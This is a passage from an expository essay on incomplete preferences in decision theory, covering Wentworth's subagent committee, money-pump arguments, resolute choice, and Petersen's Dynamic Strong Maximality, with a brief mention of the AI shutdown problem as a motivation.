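Hill (2018) notes that incomplete preferences have helped economists to model this attachment to the status quo, and that they also arise naturally in groups. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, combined the two ideas by picturing a single agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has one of the utility functions in the agent's set, and the committee makes a swap only if at least one member gains and none loses. In the career example, the member with u₁ vetoes any move from law to the clarinet, and the member with u₂ vetoes any move back. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options that contain no cycles.

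The idea of a veto came from financial markets. Traders can block deals that touch their own holdings, so no series of accepted deals can drain the market of money. But no single utility function over the market's total holdings describes its behaviour, because its response to an offer depends on how wealth is divided among the traders.

Nobody can lead the committee into a sure loss, because any member would veto a swap that lowered their score. No member's score can fall however many swaps the committee accepts, so the agent can't end up with something worse than it started with. This holds for any offers in any order, even if the agent can't foresee them. The rule also helps the person who won a career with ticket L+, since they would keep the prize and its extra €1,000.

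But the guarantee covers only what the agent had at the start, not what it could have had. The rule also doesn't help someone who must choose between law and the clarinet and has neither yet, like the person in Hammond's tree who must register with one of two agencies.

### The pizza the committee can't reach

Wentworth later concluded that the committee wastes opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) retells the conversation that changed his mind. Nate Soares, also an AI safety researcher, argued that capable traders would not keep giving up gains because of their vetoes. Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market, and an outsider offers two trades. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first, and Bob vetoes the second. If they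 had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and could have given one to Bob.

So an agent that can't be money-pumped may still pass up guaranteed gains. A person who refuses both of Elga's bets on rain has the same problem, because accepting both would guarantee $5.

Wentworth and David Lorell turned this into an argument about agents in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Their agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It has a mushroom pizza. It can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but nobody will swap mushroom for pepperoni directly. Let the committee have two members, Mo and Ana, with these scores:

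| Member | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Mo vetoes the anchovy, so the agent stays with mushroom, although both members would rather have pepperoni. Mo vetoes it because, if the agent had anchovy, Ana would veto the swap to pepperoni, and he would be stuck with his least favourite pizza. If Ana can bind herself beforehand not to use that veto, Mo can safely let the anchovy through. The agent can then swap it for pepperoni, and both members gain a point.

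Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if they contain a trio like this one, in which the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The souring test checks for the same pattern, in which the person prefers A to A− and ranks neither against B. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and contain no such trio, it behaves like a utility maximiser despite its gaps. If it has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it can have none between X and Z, since otherwise the three would form such a trio. Its unranked options therefore sort into groups of ties, and one utility function describes its choices.

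### A contract with chances in it

An agent usually doesn't know which offers it will get. Suppose it will get only one offer, with a 75% chance that it will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 25% chance that it will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Mo and Ana can agree on how to respond before they learn which offer it will be.

| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mo expects | Ana expects |
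|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Accept both swaps | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Accept anchovy one time in three, and pepperoni always | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 | 1 |

Mo would reject a contract to accept every swap, because it would usually leave him with anchovy. The randomised contract solves this by making the agent as likely to acquire an anchovy pizza (one third of 75%) as to give one up (25%). The chance of anchovy stays at 25%, so it doesn't matter how much Mo and Ana disagree about it. The contract only replaces a 25% chance of mushroom with a 25% chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer.

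The same method works for any trio. Suppose the agent prefers Z to X and ranks neither against Y. It has probability a of being offered a swap from X to Y, and probability b of being offered a swap from Y to Z. The members agree to accept these swaps with probabilities s and t, chosen so that a × s = b × t. This moves a probability of a × s from X to Z and leaves the chance of Y unchanged. A member with utility function u gains a × s × (u(Z) − u(X)), which is positive for every member who scores Z above X. Each gain is on the member's own scale, so the members don't need a common one. The method requires only that a and b are above zero.

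The members can keep signing contracts until no change would raise one expected score without lowering another. At that point, the committee behaves as if it had a single utility function. Because it can randomise, it can also reach any mixture of two reachable pairs of expected scores, so the reachable pairs form a convex region. Every point on the outer edge of such a region maximises some weighted average of the members' scores. Here the weights are 0.6 for Mo and 0.4 for Ana, which give mushroom and anchovy 1.2 each and pepperoni 2.2. The contract prescribes the same behaviour as a utility maximiser with those values, which would be indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, so it could toss a coin over that swap, and would always accept pepperoni.

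### What the contract takes for granted

Mo and Ana still have to agree on a contract. If the agent always accepts pepperoni, they both gain as long as it accepts anchovy with a probability between 2/9 and 1/2. Near 2/9 almost all of the gain goes to Mo, and near 1/2 almost all of it goes to Ana. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth objects that the members can't settle this by adding up their utilities, which have no common scale. Soares replies that they also need to know what each considers fair, and hopes there are standard solutions to such bargaining problems. If their ideas of fairness clash, the members can fail to agree and miss out on the gain.

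Mo and Ana must also sign the contract before they know which offer will come, and it must bind them afterwards. If the agent has mushroom and the coin favours the swap, Mo's score falls from 2 to 0. If it has anchovy, Ana's falls from 3 to 1. Whoever loses would then want the veto back. Mo and Ana face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by using the veto whenever it helps, but both do worse if both use it than if neither does. People can escape such dilemmas if they deal with each other indefinitely or can make binding promises. It also helps if they reason alike or can inspect each other's reasoning, which seems more likely for parts of one mind than for two traders.

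Soares expects smart agents to find a way to cooperate, because they want the resources. Wentworth answers in the dialogue that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making side deals over energy, and Soares concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. The argument is therefore a prediction about how capable agents will behave, not a description of every system with incomplete preferences.

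The version with chances also depends on a principle about gambles. The contract never replaces a pizza with one that the agent prefers. It sometimes replaces mushroom with anchovy, and it replaces anchovy with pepperoni, but the agent has no preference in either case. Its only advantage is in the overall odds, like that of ticket L+ over ticket R. Someone who thinks that the person may take R could, for the same reason, let the committee refuse the contract. This defence is weak if stochastic dominance is the better principle, as Francis and Gustafsson argue, and it fails when the agent can count on both swaps, because the agent then ends up with pepperoni instead of mushroom.

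The argument also faces difficulty with agents that have preference gaps but no members who could bargain. Wentworth has suggested that such an agent would commit itself to whatever a committee with the same preferences would agree on, but admits to not having worked through the mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell also presented the original argument as a sketch and left others to make it rigorous.

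A reader of a related essay raised a different worry. Suppose someone expects to have children and has no preference now between the children they might have. They could take a pill that would make them willing to later exchange their actual child for an equally good one and a small sum of money. The pill looks like a contract that secures a sure gain, yet almost anyone would refuse it. But once the child exists, the parent refuses to swap because they strictly prefer to keep that child, not because of a gap in their preferences. So we can't infer a gap, or a missed gain, merely from someone's reluctance to trade.

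### Whether the rule or the gap is to blame

Thornley and Sami Petersen accept that the committee wastes opportunities, but they blame the veto rule. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen traces the waste to two habits. The committee looks only one step ahead, so it treats anchovy as the final outcome, and it gives up what it has only for something it prefers. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't need either habit. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent that lacks a preference between two options may choose arbitrarily between them, so it doesn't have to keep what it has.

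An agent that looks ahead sees that it can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. Mushroom is not maximal, because the agent prefers pepperoni. Precautionary backward induction gives the same verdict, since staying with mushroom means having something worse than pepperoni, and neither anchovy nor pepperoni is worse than mushroom. So the agent should accept the anchovy, after which it may keep it or go on to pepperoni. (Foresight does the work here. Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down wouldn't be enough by itself, because an agent that stays with mushroom at the outset hasn't yet turned anything down.)

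Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force a sure loss on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. An agent that follows the veto rule is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Petersen proves that agents with gaps can be both if they follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing among whole plans. So gaps don't by themselves make an agent forgo sure gains, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument works only against agents that are short-sighted and attached to the status quo.

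The reply also works when the offers are uncertain, as long as the agent compares plans by their expected scores. It will reject the plan of vetoing both swaps, because the randomised contract scores higher for both Mo and Ana. It can still have a gap between the remaining plans. Accepting pepperoni but never anchovy scores 2.25 for Mo and 0.25 for Ana, while accepting both swaps scores 0.75 and 2.5. The agent can pick either plan and avoid waste without striking a bargain between its members.

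Wentworth gave two answers. One was that the small decision trees in these examples implicitly assume that most trades will never come up. Wentworth expected the examples to matter much less in a larger world with many more chances to trade. Petersen replied that the proofs make no assumption about the size or complexity of the tree. That is true, but the proofs guarantee only that the agent wastes nothing, and in a large tree it could still have fewer occasions to show a gap in its preferences.

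The other answer is stronger. Wentworth (2023), in *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, separates the preferences a designer puts into a decision rule from those the agent's behaviour reveals. For an AI that people want to be able to switch off, the behaviour matters. They want it to use no resources to cause or prevent a press of the off button. Replacing the veto rule with a better one stops the waste, but the designer must still show that the agent's behaviour will keep the gap. Wentworth became reasonably optimistic that this is possible, but did not think a new rule was enough to establish it. Each plan the pizza agent may pick is also the best plan for some fixed weighting of Mo and Ana, so once the agent has picked one, its later choices look like those of an agent that never had a gap.

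## Resolute choice and whether past options may count

An agent that picks a plan still has to carry it out one step at a time. Suppose the person lets the law job, A, lapse because they plan to take the clarinet job, B. A month later they must choose between B and A−, the same law job for €1,000 less, and they have no preference between the two. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen (1990) defended a kind of agent for whom the earlier plan is a reason to take B.

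A sophisticated chooser looks ahead and avoids situations in which they would choose badly. McClennen's resolute chooser adopts a plan and then makes later choices that fit it. To get past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, a sophisticated Ulysses would pay his crew to tie him to the mast, while a resolute Ulysses would sit at the tiller and ignore the song. McClennen argued that resolute choosers can avoid any trap that sophisticated choosers can, while giving up less.

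### Overriding a preference and settling a gap

Once Ulysses hears the song, he prefers to steer for the rocks, so staying on course means acting against his preference at the time. The professor whose preferences over three contracts run in a circle would also have to act against a preference to stick to a plan. If the professor plans to keep the full professorship, and the last offer is a swap to the assistant professorship, which they prefer, they can keep to the plan only by refusing the swap.

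Gustafsson considers this irrational. If the descriptions of the two contracts include everything the professor cares about, and the professor still prefers the assistant professorship, they have no reason to choose the other contract. At the last offer, they are choosing between sticking with the plan and taking the assistant professorship. Any benefit of having the plan mattered earlier, when they were deciding whether to make it.

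Other versions of resolute choice remove the conflict by changing the professor. In one, adopting a plan changes the professor's preferences to match it. Gustafsson replies that if people have to give up circular preferences to escape the dean, the money pump succeeds as an argument against those preferences. In another, adopting a plan takes away the ability to depart from it. But binding oneself this way is an extra option at the start, like the rope around Ulysses. It can't help if the tree doesn't contain it, and if the tree does, one can add a drawback that makes it not worth taking.

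A person with a preferential gap needs much less. They have no preference between A− and B, so they can follow a plan to take B without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it, and he traces it to Wlodek Rabinowicz. The approach wouldn't help the professor, who does prefer to depart, but it would keep someone with gaps out of all the pumps Gustafsson directs against incompleteness. He accepts that the objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply to this approach.

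### Rules that remember what the agent refused

An agent can get the same protection without adopting a plan by following the rule in *There are no coherence theorems*, which forbids choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has let A lapse may not take A−, so it takes B. Knowing this beforehand, it faces a choice between A and B at the first node, and either is fine.

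The rule also works in Hammond's tree, where caution did not help. Someone who registers with the first agency has given up A, which rules out A− and leaves B. Someone who registers with the second has given up B, which rules out B− and leaves A.

Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent can stop with X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it looks ahead, it goes on only when at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The rule could then conflict with those preferences only by excluding an option, say Y, that the agent prefers to the one that remains. But the rule excludes Y only if X ≻ Y. If Y ≻ Z as well, then by transitivity X ≻ Z, so both Y and Z are worse than X and the agent would have stopped. The proof requires strict preferences to be transitive, which is why an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the rule easily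 and the professor can't.

Brian Weatherson proposes a similar rule, Caprice, for agents whose beliefs are imprecise. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, he finds earlier proposals for such agents incoherent and offers Caprice as a more modest one. An agent may act on any probability in its set, but there must be a single probability on which its whole series of choices is best. In Elga's example, it is best to take only the first bet if the probability of rain is below 40%, only the second if it is above 60%, and both if it is in between. Refusing both is never best, so a person who has refused the first bet must take the second. The refusal doesn't narrow their beliefs, so Elga's complaint about the rain poncho doesn't apply.

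Thornley borrows the name Caprice for a version with utility functions. It forbids a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Weatherson's version differs from Thornley's in the way E-admissibility differs from maximality. If a series of steps leads to the orchestra's legal job, C = (4, 4), when law and the clarinet were also available, Weatherson's version forbids the series and Thornley's does not.

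### Is a refused option a sunk cost?

Elga's case of Sally is a problem for such rules, because the second bet pays her the same whether or not she has refused another one. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, points out that the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, also treats the second bet differently depending on what happened to the first, and argues that Elga's objection does not apply to it. A person who accepted the first bet still holds it, which makes the second one safe for them and changes something they care about, whereas a person who refused it holds nothing from it.

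Both sides of the dispute over separability agree that past choices matter through what they leave the agent with. They disagree only about whether what the agent could have had also matters.

Gustafsson thinks past options may not count, because an option given up is a sunk cost. It is irrational to pay for something you can keep for free, but it need not be once the free option is gone. Suppose a shopper passes up a coat at €80, and a week later has to choose between the same coat at €100 and a jacket, with no preference between them. Under Thornley's rule, they should buy the jacket, because the coat at €100 is worse than the coat at €80 they passed up. This seems an odd reason to buy a jacket, though less odd if the shopper knew all along what would be on sale and at what price, since they could have had the coat for €20 less. Money-pump arguments always assume that kind of knowledge.

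Gustafsson uses the four-offer tree to argue against the Conservative Approach. Suppose the person planned from the start to keep A and has refused the first three offers. They must now choose between A and B−, the clarinet for €1,000 less. They didn't prefer A to B−, and they decided against ending with B− only because they could have had B, which is better. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson concludes that nothing now makes it irrational to take B−. Taking B− would make their refusal of B look irrational, but that is a fault in an earlier choice and can't affect what is rational now.

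One might argue instead that the person should assume their earlier choices were rational. Refusing B made sense only as a way of getting A, so they should now take A. This is a form of forward induction, which game theorists use to draw conclusions from other players' past moves. Gustafsson replies that past moves matter in games because they help to predict future ones. At the last node there are no future moves to predict, and the person has no reason to care whether their earlier refusal turns out to have been sensible.

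Gustafsson also considers a Fine-Grained Approach, which counts how an agent reached an outcome as part of the outcome. The person might have no preference between A− and B in general, but prefer B to A−-after-turning-down-A. Taking B would then simply satisfy a preference. (Some writers speak here of a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson answers that any such preference already belongs among the agent's overall preferences.)

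One could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes finely enough. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and holds that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or avoided a money pump.

In an example from the economist Mark Machina, it seems reasonable to care about what might have been. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly.

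That is a good answer for the mother, but it leaves the career case unsettled. People do mind ending up with less than they could have had, and Gustafsson's case against such preferences mostly consists of asking why anyone would care. Still, a defender of gaps would do better not to rely on these preferences, because they protect only agents who mind being exploited. An agent that doesn't mind would need another defence.

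### Whether a plan can be a reason

Gustafsson, following Broome, holds that having decided to do something is not by itself a reason to do it. Otherwise, it seems, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. This worry is serious when the plan is bad or when the agent would now prefer to drop it. It is much less serious at the end of the four offers, where the person has no preference between A and B−. A is already as acceptable as B−, so the plan only has to settle a choice that the person's preferences leave open.

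Plans are also useful because a person who can count on carrying out the plan to keep A doesn't need to pay €1,000 at the first node to avoid a choice they might get wrong. Gustafsson could reply that by the last node they have already had this benefit, so it gives them no reason to still follow the plan. That reply is convincing for the professor, who has to give up something they prefer, but the person with a gap gives up nothing they prefer by carrying out the plan.

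Incomplete preferences may leave room for other reasons too. If Chang is right that people can give themselves a reason by committing to an option, someone who turned down A in order to become a clarinettist has a reason to take B that has nothing to do with A being a sunk cost. But someone who let A lapse without committing to anything has no such reason, and can end up with A− just as easily. Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher who writes about choice over time, holds that a series of choices can be irrational because it defeats the agent's own concerns, even if no single choice in it is a mistake. This covers the person who let A lapse, but it conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are at fault, an irrational series must contain an irrational choice.

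Defenders of resolute choice can also say that Gustafsson's test begs the question. He asks what could count against B− at the last node, but considers only the remaining options and the person's preferences between them. He finds nothing because the person has a preference gap there, and whether anything else can count is the point in dispute. Defenders could be accused of begging the question too, since they start from the idea that refused options matter. But Gustafsson has the harder task, because he wants to show people with gaps that their preferences are irrational. He therefore needs a case for separability that they have reason to accept, while they need only show that it is reasonable to reject it. His best independent case is the point about sunk costs, which is strongest when following the past would mean choosing something worse. People who sit through a dull film because they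 paid for the ticket give up a better evening, while the person who takes B gives up nothing they prefer to it.

### Moments and stretches of time

Some philosophers think rationality applies to an agent only at a given moment. Brian Hedden argues that what is rational for you now depends only on your present state of mind, so an earlier plan binds you no more than someone else's plan would. Sarah Moss defends a similar view and applies it to people whose values or beliefs leave a question unsettled. They may act on one way of settling it today and another tomorrow. Suppose the person lets A lapse because they favour the clarinet, and a month later favours law and takes A−. On this view, they have changed their mind and need not have been irrational at any point.

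On this view, as on Gustafsson's, plans have no authority, but the view also threatens his money pump. If the agent is not irrational at any moment, then ending up with A− need not be a sign of irrationality. Hedden compares the agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both be rational and still do badly. Gustafsson replies that the players do badly only because they want different things. In a money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and at each step the agent knows what it has already done, so its earlier and later selves should have no problem coordinating.

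That reply works better against the professor than against someone with preference gaps. Shared preferences don't help two people coordinate when those preferences leave both courses of action open. Knowing what the other has done would help, but under separability the later self has no reason to act on that knowledge. The earlier self can protect them both by being cautious, but in the four-offer tree that caution leads the person to pay €1,000. Moss's view is most convincing when the person has changed their mind. If they saw every offer coming and felt the same way throughout, it is harder to believe that nothing went wrong.

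Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's selves at different times, and points out a practical drawback. If choices depend only on what is still ahead, a property called separability, an agent can solve a large decision tree by dynamic programming, which starts from the end and works out the best choice in each branch separately. Without separability this method is no longer valid, because the right choice in a branch can depend on what lies outside it. Jaffray proposes ways to carry out resolute choice that avoid money pumps and need only a manageable amount of computation. Thornley's rule is simpler, but the agent has to remember correctly what it has turned down, because an agent that forgets it was offered A has no reason to refuse A−.

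## Dynamic Strong Maximality: choosing among whole plans

Sami Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), combines Thornley's ban on anything worse than a refused option with the foresight that an agent needs before it has refused anything. The agent chooses among plans, where a plan says what it will do at every node it may reach. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent may choose a plan at a given node if the plan meets two conditions:

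- (a) The plan is strongly maximal among those still available. That is, the agent prefers no available plan to it, or to any plan that a chain of indifferences connects to it.
- (b) At no earlier node was the plan strictly worse than another plan that was acceptable there.

Any plan available now was also available earlier, as the plan of reaching this node and then continuing in the same way. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences don't change. Condition (b) only breaks ties between plans that pass condition (a), so the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference.

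The rule is simpler for an agent with transitive preferences, like the person choosing between law and the clarinet. Strong Maximality is then the same as maximality, and any plan that is worse than another is also worse than some acceptable plan. So a plan passes if none of the plans open now or at an earlier node is better.

### The rule in the money pumps

In the single-souring pump, the person can take A now, or continue and choose between A− and B. At the first node, three plans are available, ending in A, A− and B. The person prefers A to A−, so only the plans ending in A and B are acceptable. If they continue, they have no preference between A− and B at the second node, and both meet condition (a). But A− was worse than A at the first node, so it fails condition (b), and they take B.

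In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the person holds A and can accept A−, A−−, B or B− in turn, or refuse all four and keep A.

| Node | Outcomes still open | Excluded by (a) | Excluded only by (b) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, A−−, B, B−, A | A−, A−−, B− | none | A, B |
| 2 | A−−, B, B−, A | A−−, B− | none | A, B |
| 3 | B, B−, A | B− | none | A, B |
| 4 | B−, A | none | B− | A |

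The person refuses the first two pay cuts, takes or refuses B as they like, and keeps A if they reach the last node. Condition (b) makes a difference only there, but the whole escape depends on it. Gustafsson's argument for accepting A− began with the danger that someone at node 4 might take B−, and the rule removes that danger. (It does so by counting B, which the person has already refused, and Gustafsson denies that refused options may count.)

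The rule also handles Elga's two bets on rain. Taking both guarantees $5, which is better than refusing both, so the acceptable plans are to take only the first bet, only the second, or both. Someone who has refused the first bet must therefore take the second. Petersen's theorems assume exact probabilities, and this person has only a range. But they make both decisions before learning anything about the weather, so each plan is a fixed gamble and the reasoning is the same as for jobs.

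### Two standards

Petersen's weaker standard, unexploitability, requires only that an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. The stronger standard, opportunism, also rules out sure losses and missed gains that the agent's preferences merely permit, so an opportunistic agent is always unexploitable. An agent that falls short of opportunism has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, meaning that its choices together serve its concerns badly even though each one seemed to serve them well.

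The first standard is easy to meet. A myopic agent looks only at the current offer and applies Strong Maximality. A trader can force it to make a swap only if it prefers what the trader offers, because otherwise it may refuse. So if a series of forced swaps left it with something worse than it started with, its strict preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Petersen concludes that when outcomes are certain, any agent with Suzumura consistent preferences is unexploitable, even without foresight.

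That result doesn't answer Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. There the agent prefers A to A−, and a principle of caution, not a preference, is supposed to make it accept A−, so the pump isn't forcing by Petersen's definition. The second standard does cover this pump, because an opportunistic agent never ends up with A−, whatever the reason. A myopic agent isn't opportunistic, since it may still swap A for B and then B for A−.

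### Naive agents and chance

A naive agent makes a new plan at each node, so under maximality alone the person may abandon the clarinet for A−. Petersen proves that a naive agent that follows DSM is opportunistic when outcomes are certain. Every plan it accepts at the start stays acceptable later, and no other plan becomes acceptable.

With transitive preferences, the proof is short. As the agent follows an acceptable plan, some alternatives become unavailable and no new ones appear, so the plan stays acceptable and the agent always has something it may do. If the agent switches plans, condition (b) guarantees that the new plan wasn't worse than any acceptable plan at the first node, so it was acceptable there too. Every outcome the agent can reach under the rule is therefore maximal in the whole tree. The agent can also reach every maximal outcome by choosing the plan that leads to it, so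 a more permissive rule would have to allow an outcome worse than another available one.

Chance makes it harder to choose among plans, because a plan must then cover events that may not happen. With ticket L+ from earlier, the person can swap the prize once the coin has landed, trading A+ for B on heads or B+ for A on tails.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected scores on u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
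| Keep the prize either way | A+ | B+ | (6, 6) |
| Swap on heads only | B | B+ | (0.5, 10.5) |
| Swap on tails only | A+ | A | (10.5, 0.5) |
| Swap either way | B | A | (5, 5) |

The last plan is worse than the first, so DSM excludes it and permits the other three. This deals with the case in which the person chose L+ and then gave up its advantage. But it works only if they stick to one plan however the coin lands. Whichever side comes up, swapping is part of a permitted plan, the one that swaps only on that side. Someone who waited to see the coin and then picked the plan that allowed a swap would in effect follow the excluded plan.

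Petersen's theorem for naive agents under uncertainty assumes plan-independent probabilities, meaning that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Coin flips satisfy this assumption, but a puzzle by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, which Petersen mentions, does not. In a simplified version, two boxes stand in front of you. One holds €1,000. The other is made of glass, and a predictor has probably put €1 million in it if you are someone who would see the million and still leave the €1,000 behind. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you take the €1,000 whenever the glass box is empty. Planning to leave the €1,000 when you see the million is then worth about €990,000 in expectation, and planning to take both is worth €11,000.

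A naive agent that values plans in this way will plan to leave the €1,000. Once it sees the million in the glass box, which nothing can now empty, it will prefer to take both and abandon its plan. Preferential gaps don't cause this failure, since the agent ranks all sums of money and an agent with complete preferences does the same thing. Petersen attributes the failure to naive choice itself.

### Why working backwards needs the new rule

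Sophisticated agents predict their later choices by backward induction, which gives no prediction at a node where two options are unranked or equally good. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that the agent solve a separate version of the tree for each option it might choose at such a node, then compare the solutions. In the single-souring pump, one version assumes that the person will take A− at the second node, and its solution is A. The other assumes that they will take B, and its solutions are A and B. The person can therefore settle on either A or B. If they plan to take B, they stick to that plan unless they have a positive reason to deviate.

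Splitting works here because the person's preferences are transitive. Petersen wanted theorems for the wider class of Suzumura consistent agents, for whom Strong Maximality with splitting can fail. In Richard Bradley's example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but doesn't rank Ann against Carol. If all three are candidates for a prize, Strong Maximality permits only Ann. Now suppose the teacher can give Ann the prize today or wait and choose between Bob and Carol tomorrow. Working backwards, the teacher starts with tomorrow's choice, where Bob and Carol tie. If Carol would win tomorrow, today's choice is between Ann and Carol, and the teacher may choose either. So Carol can win, because backward induction never compares her with Ann and Bob together. This happens because Strong Maximality violates the union condition.

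Ruling out Carol matters even though the teacher doesn't prefer Ann to her, and adding a fourth pupil, Dan, shows this more clearly. The teacher ranks Carol above Dan but doesn't rank Dan against Ann. Today the teacher can give Dan the prize or wait and choose among the other three tomorrow. Ann would win tomorrow, so today's choice is between Dan and Ann. Dan may therefore get the prize, although the teacher ranks Carol above him and could have waited and chosen her.

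Condition (a) of DSM prevents both results because it requires the teacher to compare all the plans open today. This comparison rules out Bob because the teacher prefers Ann, Carol because she ties with Bob, and Dan because the teacher prefers Carol. Petersen proves that backward induction with DSM and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal outcome under certainty. The corresponding result for uncertainty doesn't need plan-independent probabilities.

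That last theorem covers the glass box, but it guarantees only that a sophisticated agent chooses a strongly maximal plan from those it would in fact carry out. The agent foresees that it would take both boxes, so it doesn't count leaving the €1,000 among those plans, and it can expect about €11,000. A resolute agent would leave the €1,000 and can expect about €990,000.

Resolute agents are the easiest case, and Petersen omits the formal proofs. An agent that picks an acceptable plan at the start and carries it out can't follow a plan that was worse than another available at the start. This holds with or without chance events, and whether or not the agent has gaps. But the agent may have to act against its preferences, as it must in front of the glass box. Jaffray sees whether people can actually do this as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. The problem doesn't come up in the career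 trees.

| Agent | Rule | Certain outcomes | Chance events independent of later plans | Other chance events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | unexploitable only | not covered | not covered |
| Naive | DSM | opportunistic | opportunistic | no guarantee |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality with splitting | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Sophisticated | DSM with splitting | opportunistic | opportunistic | opportunistic among plans it would carry out |
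| Resolute | acceptable plan fixed at the start | opportunistic | opportunistic | opportunistic |

### What the theorems refute

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid passing up sure gains by following DSM. It does not have to contract its preferences into something like complete ones, as Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?*. For example, no single utility function can represent an agent that prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between each of them and B. With DSM, that agent can still get through any finite tree without choosing a worse plan over a better one. So the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated plans is false. Thornley had already shown that no theorem established it, and Petersen adds a method for constructing counterexamples.

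Petersen has since developed the work into a paper for the journal *Theory and Decision*, "Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Aumann's doubts about completeness seem to clash with the common view that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time. The paper's aim is to find the most permissive rule that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences could follow. This aim is sensible because a rule that excluded more than necessary would defeat part of the purpose of having preference gaps.

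The theorems don't show that gaps are rational. They measure loss by the agent's own preferences, so an agent that preferred no option to any other would be perfectly opportunistic whatever it did. They also compare plans under uncertainty by expected scores on every function in the agent's set. Someone who agrees with Schoenfield that the person may choose ticket R over L+ would not accept that a plan is worse merely because every function gives it a lower expected score. And since Petersen assumes exact probabilities, the results for uncertainty apply to gaps in tastes, but not to gaps that come from a range of probabilities that shifts as the agent learns.

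### What the rule demands of an agent

DSM gives weight to options that are no longer open, and this isn't peculiar to Petersen's version. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) examines whether a wide variety of choice rules for agents with imprecise probabilities or utilities give the same solution to part of a tree when the agent considers that part alone as when it considers the whole tree. DSM does not do so in the single-souring pump, where it permits both A− and B if the choice between them stands alone, but only B if A was offered first. In general, almost no rule except maximising expected utility has this property, although others have it in restricted kinds of tree. Requiring it from the start therefore comes close to requiring a single utility function, and a defender of gaps can hardly be expected to accept that requirement.

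An agent must also know its plans to compare them, and the number of plans grows very fast. Suppose the agent faces five rounds, each consisting of a coin toss and then a yes-or-no choice. It may respond differently to every sequence of tosses, so each plan fixes 62 responses, and there are 2⁶², or more than four quintillion, plans. A utility maximiser could work backwards through the tree's 682 choice nodes and settle each one once. An agent that overlooks a branch can make a mistake whether or not its preferences are complete. But if the mistake leaves it with only options that are worse than something it gave up, condition (b) doesn't distinguish between those options.

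Finally, the rule gives no way to choose among the plans it permits. It permits both law and the clarinet, and it also permits the orchestra's legal job, C = (4, 4), if the agent can't toss a coin between the other two. It also shares a weakness that Seamus Bradley found in maximality, which is that it can permit a very poor bet. An opportunistic agent might make many such choices without ever forgoing a sure gain.

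An agent can find an acceptable plan with little computation, even in a very large tree, by giving each utility function a positive weight and working backwards through the tree to maximise the weighted sum. No available plan can score higher than this plan on one function and at least as high on the rest, because its weighted sum would then be higher too. But an agent that used the same weights in every tree would behave just like one with complete preferences.

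## Trammelling: does the agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), Petersen's rule for choosing among whole plans, doesn't need fixed weights on its utility functions, but it can look as if it has them. In the single-souring pump, once a person has let the law job, A, lapse, DSM requires them to take the clarinet, B, over the worse-paid law job, A−, although they have no preference between the two. An observer who saw a hundred such people make that choice, but not the earlier one, would conclude that they preferred the clarinet.

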